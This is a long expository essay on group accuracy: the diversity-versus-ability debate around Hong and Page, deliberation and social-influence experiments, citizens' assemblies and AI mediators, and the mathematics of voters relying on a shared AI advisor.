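The formula holds because each person's error is the difference between the guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel across the group because differences from an average add up to zero, leaving the spread plus the group's squared error.

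Since the spread is never negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But the group doesn't always beat its best member. Here, the people who guessed 20 and 30 each miss by 5, and so does the group.

The formula does not imply that a group should increase its spread, because a larger spread usually comes with larger individual errors. If the guesses are 0, 20 and 40, the spread and the average individual squared error both rise by 200, and the group still misses by 5. Sometimes a worse guess helps. If the third person says 45 instead of 30, she misses by 20 instead of 5, but the average becomes exactly 25. If she says 75, the spread is larger still and the average misses by 10.

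The formula holds in all these cases, so it can't show when diversity is worth a loss of accuracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the roles of ability and diversity in it "asymmetric". If every member guesses correctly, the group is right without any spread, but no amount of spread guarantees that the group will be close. Similarly, low correlation between yes-or-no votes doesn't make a majority accurate if the voters are less accurate than chance.

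### Hong and Page's simulation

The formula covers groups that average their guesses. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) studied teams that search for a good solution to a problem, such as the most efficient design for an engine. Their simulation has 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher is a simple program that follows a rule of three different clockwise jumps, each 1 to 12 steps long, in a fixed order. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules.

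Suppose a searcher with the rule (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194 on a smaller ring of 200 points. It first compares point 194 with point 195, one step ahead. If 195 is worse, it stays where it is and tries point 198, four steps ahead. If 198 is better, it moves there and tries eleven steps ahead, which wraps around to point 9. It keeps cycling through its three jumps until none of them leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of the points where it stops, over all possible starting points.

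Team members search in turn, each going as far as it can from where the previous one stopped. After the last member's turn, the first tries again, and the team stops only when no member can find anything better. Hong and Page compared teams of the highest-scoring searchers with teams drawn at random. They measured diversity by counting the positions at which two rules differ. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

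| Team size | Longest jump | Score of the best searchers | Score of random searchers | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random teams won each time because the best searchers are too alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found that on one ring all nine of the best rules contained the jumps 4 and 12. When one member of such a team is stuck, the others are often stuck too. Random teams usually have more jumps to try, since ten random rules together contain all twelve jumps 46 percent of the time and lack only one another 41 percent of the time.

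The result is reliable within this setup. Over 1,000 different rings, Grim and colleagues' random teams of nine scored 94.82 on average and teams of the best searchers scored 92.53, and the random team won on 97.6 percent of the rings. However, diversity only had to make up for a small difference in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best of all the searchers scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The members of a random team of ten averaged 85.6, compared with 87.1 for the top ten. The difference in ability between trained surgeons and people chosen at random from the general population would be far larger.

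### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offer as an explanation of the simulation. It concerns a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is the best, and a pool of problem solvers who all value the solutions in the same way. Each solver takes a starting solution and returns another, or the same one if stuck. The theorem assumes that:

- no solver ever returns a worse solution, and applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once
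- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver would move on from it
- one solver has a higher average score than any other
- a team stops only where all its members are stuck.

Solvers are then drawn independently from the pool, and the same solver can be drawn many times. The conclusion is that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ < N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ from a separate draw of N.

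*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, an influential 2014 critique by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, explains the proof with a die. Each face represents one of six solvers, and number 1 is the best. A team chosen by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six solvers, and a team with all six always reaches the best solution because at least one of them can improve on any other. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly all copies of solver 1, who sometimes fails, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with one of them, and Thompson calls it trivial.

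She also found a gap in it. Suppose a team has reached one of two equally good solutions. One member stays put, a second switches to the other solution, and a third switches back. The assumptions hold, but nobody ever reaches the best solution. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value closes the gap. Grim and colleagues regard this as a minor correction, and note that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book.

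The assumption about copies is harder to defend when the solvers are people. Thompson points out that ten copies of one program would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten painters would divide up the walls. Hong and Page acknowledge that identical copies are an artifact of the finite version of their theorem, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not identical. This partly answers the objection, but a real team of similar specialists could still divide the work.

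Hong and Page introduce their result with a firm that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 who scored highest after the top scorer and 20 chosen at random. Romaniega objects that the theorem compares the single best applicant, rather than either of these teams, with a team large enough to contain everyone needed to outperform her, usually including her. He also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, using teams whose members can block one another's suggestions. He offers it only to show how much depends on the assumptions, not as a claim about society. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept Hong and Page's proof but think a result about very large numbers of solvers can't guide a choice between two real teams.

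The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation, because its third assumption fails there. From the second-highest point on the ring, the only improvement is the highest point. Searchers jump at most 20 steps, so they can reach it directly only if it lies within the next 20 points, which has about a 1 percent chance. Otherwise, every searcher that lands on the second-highest point is stuck.

### Randomness or diversity

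Thompson reproduced the simulation and accepts that the random teams win, but she attributes their success to randomness. Mathematicians have long known that algorithms making random choices often do well. To test whether diversity explained the result, she built several teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. Each did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity were the cause, she argues, the most diverse teams should have done best.

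This test's weakness is its measure of diversity, which treats the rules (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different because they differ in every position. But they contain the same three jumps, so a team gains little by having both. Grim and colleagues instead built teams non-randomly so that their rules contained as many different jumps as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones. Random teams do well because they usually cover most of the available jumps.

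Grim and colleagues also describe two published defenses of Hong and Page. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, argued in 2019 that recent work on the complexity of algorithms undermines Thompson's appeal to randomness, and that by some measures diverse teams are clearly stronger than random ones. In 2017 Daniel Kuehn argued that Thompson's other criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result.

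Singer's defense is convincing within the simulation, since the teams built for coverage did better than the random ones. The strength of Kuehn's defense depends on which use of the result he is defending. Some researchers cite the result for the modest claim that the best team does not always consist of the best individuals, and the simulation supports that. Others cite it to show that diversity generally improves decisions, but a single simulated problem can't establish that.

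### When ability carries over

On a random ring, a high score is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues found that all the best rules on one ring included the jumps 4 and 12, but none of the best rules on the next two rings included either. A searcher's success on one random ring does not predict its success on another. The "best" searchers in the original simulation are therefore not experts in the ordinary sense, in which someone good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's.

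Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother so that expertise would be possible. They gave random values only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight lines, so that neighboring solutions had similar values. A rule's success on one of these rings did predict its success on another. Nearly all the best rules included a jump of 1, which lets a rule climb a slope to its top. On all but the least smooth rings, they also included a jump of 12, which can cross a valley.

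When the points with random values were more than about four steps apart on average, the teams of the best searchers beat the random teams, but only slightly. At an average distance of six, the teams of the best searchers scored 0.760 and the random teams 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random teams regain the advantage under other conditions. On a ring with an average distance of eight, the best searchers win if jumps can be at most 12 steps long, but random teams win if they can be up to 24. With more possible jumps, a team of similar searchers covers a smaller share of them. Random teams also do better when the members, instead of taking turns, all search from the same point at once and continue from the best discovery. Larger teams favor random searchers too, but smaller ones favor the best. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly reports that random groups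 tend to search more widely than experts if the problem is rugged enough and many search methods are available.

Reijula and Kuorikoski also object that ability means nothing on a random ring, because the ring has no pattern for a skilled searcher to use. In a companion paper, *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022), they call the original problem "impoverished". Their alternative adds a staircase of rising values that a searcher can climb only with particular jumps, such as 5 and 12, so ability means having the right jumps. Teams of the best searchers beat random teams when teams are small and the staircase requires few different jumps. Random teams do slightly better when teams are large and the staircase requires many.

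They also tested an older model by Hong and Page, in which a problem is a series of yes-or-no decisions and each rule reverses some of the answers. When searches began at random points and the order of the rules varied, neither kind of team did systematically better.

All of these results come from simulations, and the evidence from people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, but ability usually mattered more when they solved difficult technical or mathematical problems. The second finding fits poorly with Hong and Page's simulation, which they meant to represent hard problems, and the first has more to do with averaging guesses.

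### Teams of AI models

Engineers now face a similar choice between diversity and ability when they have several AI models work on one task. In 2024 Wang and colleagues found that combining the answers of different models gave better results than any single model, but in 2025 Li and colleagues found that a team of copies of one strong model did better than a mix of different models. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, noticed that both studies had used a model to blend all the answers into one, and suspected that the benefit of diversity depends on how the team reaches its final answer.

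Teams worked on 42 tasks in seven categories, and a panel of AI judges compared each team's output with that of a single model, Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus alone.

| Team | How it reached its final answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Judges picked the best answer | 0.810 |
| Copies of Opus | Judges picked the best answer | 0.512 |
| Different models | Majority vote | 0.496 |
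| Different models | A model blended the answers | 0.179 |

Averaging works for numbers because overestimates offset underestimates, but a good essay and a bad one don't have a useful midpoint. A judge that can recognize the good essay benefits from having varied essays to choose from, so it gains almost nothing when they all come from copies of one model and are nearly alike.

Maryanskyy and colleagues calculate how good a judge must be for a diverse team to beat the best single model. Suppose the single model's answers have an average quality of 80. The diverse team's answers average 74, but the best answer in each set averages 86. A judge who picks at random gets 74 on average, and a perfect judge gets 86. The team beats the single model if the judge gets more than halfway from 74 to 86, because (80 − 74)/(86 − 74) = 0.5. If the weaker models are much worse, the judge has to be better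 than this.

The measured advantage is probably too large. The evaluation was partly circular because judging determined both which answers the team submitted and how well they scored. When independent judges repeated the evaluation, win rates were 53 to 67 percent lower, although the ranking of the methods was nearly the same. The tasks were also mostly open-ended, so a win means the judges preferred an answer. In an unplanned comparison, adding a much weaker model to a diverse team was associated with better results. This would fit Hong and Page's idea, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

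Counting how often models disagree may also mislead engineers who want to pick a diverse team. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 83.0 percent of 500 test questions correctly, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 answered 61.8 percent. The two models must give different answers to at least 21 percent of the questions, even if the weaker one knows nothing that the stronger one doesn't. In that case, their disagreement would look like diversity but reflect only the difference in ability.

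### Landemore's argument for rule by the many

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's result to argue that democracy, which she models as discussion among equals combined with majority rule, tends to make better decisions than rule by a few. She reasons that nobody can predict which problems a country will face in the coming decades, so nobody can choose in advance the people whose ways of thinking will suit those problems. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the greatest variety of ways of thinking. Since that variety matters more to a group than its members' individual ability, an inclusive democracy should solve problems better. She also concludes that countries should replace elected representatives with citizens chosen by lot.

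The criticism applies to Landemore's step from variety to better solutions, which relies on Hong and Page. She describes their theorem as showing that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega replies that a group of Einsteins does no better than a single Einstein only because the theorem assumes it, and that a large enough random group probably includes an Einstein. In *Diversität und Demokratie*, Berger, Singer and colleagues make a related objection to citing the simulation against epistocracy. They argue that its best performers are not experts, so beating them doesn't show that a diverse public would beat experts.

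Landemore's premise about uncertainty is a partial reply. If a country's problems were as unrelated as random rings, the people who had done best on the last problem would have no special ability on the next one, and would probably still think alike. A random group would then have an even larger advantage over them than in the original simulation. But political problems are rarely that unrelated. An official who has handled one banking crisis probably knows something useful about the next, so the smoother rings model her situation better.

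The criticism does not support epistocracy either. Even on the smoother rings, the best searchers were only slightly ahead, and Grim and colleagues knew exactly which searchers were best. They also found that teams mixing the best searchers with random ones were in many respects better than teams of either kind alone, which favors including specialists without handing them the decision.

It is also unclear how much the simulation supports including everyone. Twenty random searchers scored 94.72 and ten scored 94.53, because ten already had nearly all of the twelve jumps. People have many more than twelve ways of thinking about politics, so a political assembly would need more than ten members to cover them. But once it covered them, further members would add little. The result therefore fits Landemore's proposal for assemblies chosen by lot better than it fits a vote of the whole public.

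Another difficulty is that the relay involves no vote. In the simulation, the whole team moves when any member finds a higher value, and only then. Everyone agrees on which values are higher, so no single move can make things worse. An extra member may still lead the team to a point where everyone is stuck, when the others would have reached a higher value without that member. Under majority rule, a citizen who finds a better solution has to persuade a majority that it is better. The others can outvote someone who is right, which is why the expert in an earlier example would have done better alone than with two weaker voters.

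## How discussion before a vote changes its accuracy

A citizen who has found a better solution can persuade others only if people talk before they vote. Condorcet's theorem leaves this out because it assumes that voters act independently. Discussion may make each vote more accurate, because people learn from one another, but it also reduces the benefit of combining votes, because people end up relying on the same information and vote more alike.

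### Sharing information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains both effects with a diagram of causes. Each source of information, such as a witness, has an arrow to the vote of everyone who relies on it. When a juror tells the others about a source, she adds an arrow from that source to each of their votes. If the jurors share everything, every source has an arrow to every vote, so each juror draws on more sources than before and the jurors differ less from one another. A group whose members already know the same things gains little from talking, because it has few arrows left to add.

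Suppose three jurors have each heard a different witness, and each witness is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the jurors vote without talking, each juror is right with probability 0.7, and the majority is right with probability 0.784. If they first tell one another what they heard, each can follow the verdict that at least two witnesses support, so each juror is now right with probability 0.784. But all three then cast the same vote, so the majority is no more accurate than it was without discussion.

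The group does gain if some witnesses are more reliable than others and the jurors can tell which. They can then all follow the most reliable witness, as the earlier group of three did better by following its expert than by taking a majority vote.

Incomplete discussion can make a majority less accurate. Suppose that each witness is again right with probability 0.7, but only one juror speaks. The other two jurors then know what her witness and their own witness said, and each toss a coin when the two disagree. Each juror is still right with probability 0.7, but majority accuracy falls from 0.784 to about 0.721 because one witness now influences all three votes.

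Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three ways in which voting without discussion wastes evidence. It can count widely known evidence too often, as when three of five jurors have heard the same witness and that witness alone decides the verdict. It gives no extra weight to people with better evidence. It also fails to combine facts that matter only together, for example when one juror knows that the thief was left-handed and another knows that the defendant is. Successful discussion reduces all three problems. But Dietrich and Spiekermann also found four kinds of situation in which discussion makes the majority less accurate, each time because widely known evidence counts for even more than before. A simple example is a jury in which only one juror speaks.

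People may also choose what to share. *Deliberation and Epistemic Democracy* (Pivato and Ding, 2019) models a group whose members reveal private information to persuade the others, and change their own views as they learn. Whether discussion improves the group's performance in the model depends on the voting rule, the size of the group and whether it includes neutral members whom the others try to persuade.

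### Experiments on social influence

Experiments can measure how much people's judgments converge and whether the group becomes more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing.

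In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, letting students see other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread of their guesses without significantly reducing the group's error. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. The researchers conclude that a government taking advice from such a group could easily mistake agreement for accuracy.

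The formula for averaged guesses implies that if the spread shrinks and the group's squared error stays the same, the members' average squared error falls by as much as the spread. The students therefore did improve individually, on average, like the three jurors who shared their witnesses, and some of their extra confidence was justified.

The choice of average matters too. A few students made enormous guesses, so the ordinary average for Switzerland's population per square kilometer was 2,644, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues judged each group by its geometric mean, which limits the effect of very high guesses and gave 132 for this question. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions. Students who saw the inflated ordinary average tended to revise upward, toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in the group's error, and that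 the error might not fall on other questions.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier research had found that feedback from other people, whether statistics or arguments, improved accuracy. The findings may differ because the effect depends on who influences whom.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how seeing other people's estimates changes a group's accuracy, using online groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised twice. In one kind of group, everyone had four connections. In the other, one dominant member was connected to everybody, and the rest saw only that person's estimate. A control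 group revised without seeing anyone else's estimates. The table gives the error of the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the participants' first estimates.

| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal connections | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Dominant member on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Dominant member on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

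Groups whose members were equally connected became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials, even though the spread of their estimates fell by more than 40 percent. If everyone had been equally willing to revise, the estimates would have converged on the original average and the group's error would not have changed. But people whose first estimates were worse tended to revise more, so the average moved toward the truth.

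Whether a dominant member helped or harmed the group depended on whether her estimate fell on the same side of the group's average as the truth. It did for 30 of 57 estimates, about as often as chance would predict. Choosing a reliable person for the central position would have been difficult, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another.

### Debates in small groups

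In both experiments, participants saw only numbers and could not explain their answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people argue face to face. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

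The average of four groups' answers after discussion had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Having a second try does not explain this, since estimates for the questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3 percent. The groups also did not seem to be applying a simple rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, because all seven simulated rules did worse than the real groups. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants mostly reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

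Discussion made answers more similar within groups but more different between them, which is useful when pooling answers across groups. The pooled answers of five people from five different groups were, on average, more accurate after discussion than those of the whole crowd had been before it. Five people from the same group have heard the same arguments, so pooling their answers helps less.

Only 280 groups in the experiment had complete data from every member, and the questions had numerical answers in which nobody had a political stake. The size of the gain also depends on comparing groups with the crowd's average, which a few wild guesses can distort, although the researchers removed the most extreme ones. The result supports having many small groups deliberate separately, but it does not show that a single large discussion would do as well.

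### Why the results differ

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how concentrated the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed relative to the truth.

Suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, for an average of 50. If the true number is 30, four of the five guesses are on the same side of the average as the truth, so whoever talks most will probably pull the average in the right direction. If the true number is 70, only the person who guessed 150 is on the same side as the truth, so the most talkative member will probably pull the average in the wrong direction.

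Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested this explanation with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in an online chat, and the other half only exchanged numerical estimates. Discussion made the group more accurate in 69 percent of cases when most first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, but in only 40 percent when most were on the other side. The distribution of first estimates made little difference to the groups that only exchanged estimates.

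The chats gave some people much more influence than others, and a group was more likely to improve if its most talkative member was on the side of the truth. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Becker and colleagues suggest ensuring that everyone participates equally, or splitting a large group into small, overlapping ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann do not think participation has to be equal. Equal participation is a good rule when nobody knows who is better informed, but a juror who heard three witnesses that no other juror heard should speak longer than one who heard none.

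Exchanging numbers improved the average in only 45 percent of cases in this experiment. The earlier benefit in groups with equal connections is therefore not a general law. It depends on accurate people revising less than inaccurate ones, which did not always happen here.

This explanation accounts for past results better than it predicts new ones, because predicting requires knowing which side of the group's average the truth is on, and a group that knew that would already know how to improve its answer. Sometimes there are clues, though. If people are guessing a large quantity and a few guesses are absurdly high, the truth is probably below the average, as are most of the guesses.

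The effect of discussion is even harder to predict for yes-or-no votes. Suppose the same five people vote on whether the number is greater than 45, and four vote no. If they then share their estimates and settle on the average of 50, all five vote yes, although the group's average hasn't changed. If the true number is 30, discussion has turned a right decision into a wrong one, and if it is 48, discussion has corrected a mistake. According to *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), there is no known way to predict whether social influence will make a two-option vote more or less accurate.

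### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Some forms of discussion also give participants new information, with the aim of raising their competence. A *citizens' assembly* brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several days and write recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In the first one, held in Britain in 1994 on the subject of crime, participants' opinions and their scores on factual questions both changed.

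Several countries have since held such events on AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organized a deliberative poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave. Afterward, majorities were willing to let chatbots use a person's past conversations and behave in humanlike ways, as long as users knew about it. The following month, eleven members of the British public attended talks held around the government's AI Safety Summit and drew up recommendations. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met over three weekends to write a vision for AI in the European Union. That March, the Taiwanese government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and recruited about 450 people to discuss AI and online deception, including fraudulent advertisements.

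These events show what people think after they have had time and information, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether people were right. An opinion survey records the same change whether participants learned something true or the briefing favored one side. A test of factual knowledge would help distinguish the two, but people who know more facts may still judge a proposal badly, like the football fans who estimated scores well and still made bad bets. None of the events had an answer key for its main question, such as how humanlike a chatbot should be.

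Everyone at an assembly hears the same expert briefing, so it is a common cause of all their votes. Suppose each member is right with probability 0.55 without a briefing, 0.7 after a sound one, and 0.3 after a misleading one. If 80 percent of briefings are sound and the rest are misleading, briefings raise average competence to 0.62, but their effect on the majority's accuracy depends on the size of the group.

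| Members | Majority accuracy without briefing | Majority accuracy with briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The middle column assumes that uninformed members err independently, so it overstates the accuracy of large groups. People in a real public read the same newspapers and share prejudices, so the group's accuracy would be lower than 0.999 and a briefing might well improve it. Still, the table shows why a small assembly gains more from a briefing than a large one, and why adding members does not protect an assembly from biased experts.

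Organizers could reduce this risk by dividing the members into panels and having different people prepare each panel's briefing. If every panel's views shifted in the same direction, no single briefing could explain the change. The experiment in Buenos Aires suggests that pooling the panels' answers could also improve accuracy. The panels would still share any mistakes that most experts make, and their members might privately consult the same chatbot between sessions.

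### AI systems as mediators

A moderator can make participation more equal, but skilled moderators are expensive. Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls uses software to manage the speaking queue, limit how long each person talks and encourage quiet members to contribute. This kind of software affects who speaks but does not write anything for the group.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study of a system that writes statements for a group. They named the system the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and rational discussion. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model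 predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses a winner from the predicted rankings, as in an election. The members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The researchers repeated the study in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the system would outperform a skilled facilitator.

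AI has since summarized much larger discussions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted ideas for its future and voted on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used the Gemini model to sort and summarize the results, which showed broad agreement on many proposals. AI had less influence on what residents agreed to than in Tessler's experiment, because they voted on statements by other residents.

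Neither project measured whether the agreed statements were correct. Tessler and colleagues point out that their system does not check facts, and they trained it to find statements people would endorse. A statement can win endorsement by repeating what most members already believe, which is the evidence a vote tends to count too often. The system may do better, since the researchers found that successful statements also incorporated dissenting views. But if one member knows a decisive fact that the rest find unwelcome, a statement that includes it may be less popular than one that leaves it out.

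The strength of a group's agreement as evidence depends on how much more likely its members are to agree when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose two options are equally likely to be correct. If five people who judge independently, each with competence 0.6, all choose the same option, it is correct with probability 0.88. Now suppose a mediator drafts a statement in favor of one option without knowing which is correct. The statement is so well written that each person independently endorses it with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. If all five endorse it, it is correct with probability only 0.64. If they were equally likely to endorse it either way, their agreement would be no evidence that it is right.

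One AI mediator could also write statements for thousands of groups that have never met, whereas each dominant member in the 2017 experiment influenced 39 people. Unlike those members, a mediator summarizes what the others think, so an accurate one passes on the group's information. But a mediator that consistently softens one kind of objection will do so in every group. If a hundred panels using that mediator reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a different one.

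Organizers can check for this by assigning different mediators to similar groups and comparing the results. They can also ask everyone to vote privately before the mediator writes its first statement. If most members already favored the conclusion, those votes support it independently of the mediator. If most were against it and changed their minds, organizers can ask which new facts or arguments persuaded them and have an outsider check the facts.

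## What happens when a group consults one shared AI advisor

People can also consult an AI system privately before they vote. If the system knows more than they do, each person votes better, but the group depends more on a single source. One can use the opinion-leader model to calculate which effect is larger.

### The opinion-leader model

The idea of a shared advisor is older than AI advisors. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) considers voters who follow an opinion leader some of the time and otherwise choose independently. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) assumes that the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. That assumption would make little sense for an AI system that people consult because they expect it to know more than they do. Karge reports that Kai Spiekermann and Robert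 Goodin later dropped it.

Suppose each voter is right with probability p when she judges alone. The advisor is right with probability a and does not vote. Each voter, independently of the others, adopts the advisor's answer with probability c, the reliance rate, and otherwise keeps her own.

If the advisor is right, a voter can be right by following it or by judging correctly herself, so her probability of being right is c + (1 − c)p. If the advisor is wrong, she is right only if she ignores it and judges correctly, which has probability (1 − c)p. Weighting the two cases by a and 1 − a gives her overall accuracy:

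ca + (1 − c)p

She therefore gains c(a − p) from the advisor, which is positive whenever the advisor is more accurate than she is.

The group's accuracy needs one more step. Once the advisor has given its answer, the voters are conditionally independent, so Condorcet's formula applies to each case separately. Writing M(x) for the accuracy of a majority whose members are independently right with probability x, the group is right with probability

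a × M(c + (1 − c)p) + (1 − a) × M((1 − c)p)

The worked examples below are calculations from these formulas with invented numbers, and nobody has measured them in a real electorate.

### Better voters, worse majority

Suppose 101 voters judge independently, each with a 0.6 probability of being right. They then consult a shared advisor that is right with probability 0.8, and each voter independently has a 0.5 probability of adopting its answer. Each voter's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70. When the advisor is right, about 80 percent of votes are correct and the majority is almost always right. When it is wrong, only about 30 percent are correct and the majority is almost always wrong. The majority is therefore right about as often as the advisor, so its accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.80.

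| Reliance rate | Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 101 | Majority of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.167 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As reliance grows, every voter improves and the majority gets worse. In a large group the loss begins abruptly. The majority can overrule a mistaken advisor as long as more than half the votes are still correct, which requires (1 − c)p > ½, or

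c < 1 − 1/(2p)

At p = 0.6 this threshold is one sixth. At p = 0.51 it is only about 2 percent, so a group whose members are barely better than chance loses its protection when very few of them follow the advisor. Even voters who are always right on their own can't overrule a wrong advisor that more than half of them follow.

When the reliance rate is below the threshold, a large enough group voting by majority is almost certain to be right even if the advisor is always wrong. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for voters of unequal competence, any finite number of options, and an advisor of any accuracy. Its threshold is d/(1 + d), where d is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival in voters' private judgments. With two options and equally competent voters, d is 2p − 1 and the two formulas agree. With many options, d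 is often small. If 30 percent of voters would privately choose the correct option and 20 percent the most popular wrong one, d is 0.1, and a reliance rate of about 9 percent is enough for a mistaken advisor to make that wrong option win.

Such small reliance would be hard to notice in the votes. Karge shows that when the advisor is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is c². At p = 0.6, the threshold of one sixth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03.

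If a voter is right 60 percent of the time and the advisor 80 percent, following the advisor more often improves her own vote. Her vote alone hardly affects the majority, so she has no reason to rely on the advisor less. *Are good leaders truly good?*, a 2023 paper in the journal Analysis, argues that the jury theorem can fail when an opinion leader is reliable, so good leaders may be bad for democracies that rely on votes to find the truth. In the model above, a more accurate advisor never hurts the majority if the reliance rate stays the same, but people are likely to follow a good advisor more often. If the advisor is right 65 percent of the time and the reliance rate is 10 percent, the majority in a large group is almost always right. If the advisor is right 90 percent of the time and the reliance rate is 50 percent, the majority is right at most 90 percent of the time.

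### When the advisor helps

If voters are below chance, the shared advisor helps the group instead. Let p = 0.45 and keep the other numbers the same. Without the advisor, a majority vote of 101 people is right with probability 0.16. With it, each voter's accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.625 and the majority's rises to 0.80. In a large group, any reliance rate above one eleventh is enough to make the majority almost always right when the advisor is right, because more than half of the votes are then correct.

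The more important case is a public that is competent on average but shares misleading evidence, because the figure of 0.98 for the unaided majority does not apply there. Suppose that voters are right with probability 0.7 in 75 percent of cases and 0.3 in the 25 percent where the evidence is misleading. Their average competence is again 0.6, but their majority is right only 75 percent of the time, however many of them vote. With a reliance rate of 0.5, the advisor decides the result in both kinds of case, and the majority's accuracy rises to 0.80.

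| | Each voter alone | Each voter with advisor | Majority of 101 alone | Majority of 101 with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters err independently | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Voters share misleading evidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A researcher who tested people one at a time, with and without the advisor, would get the same results for both publics, so such tests cannot show whether the advisor helps or harms the majority.

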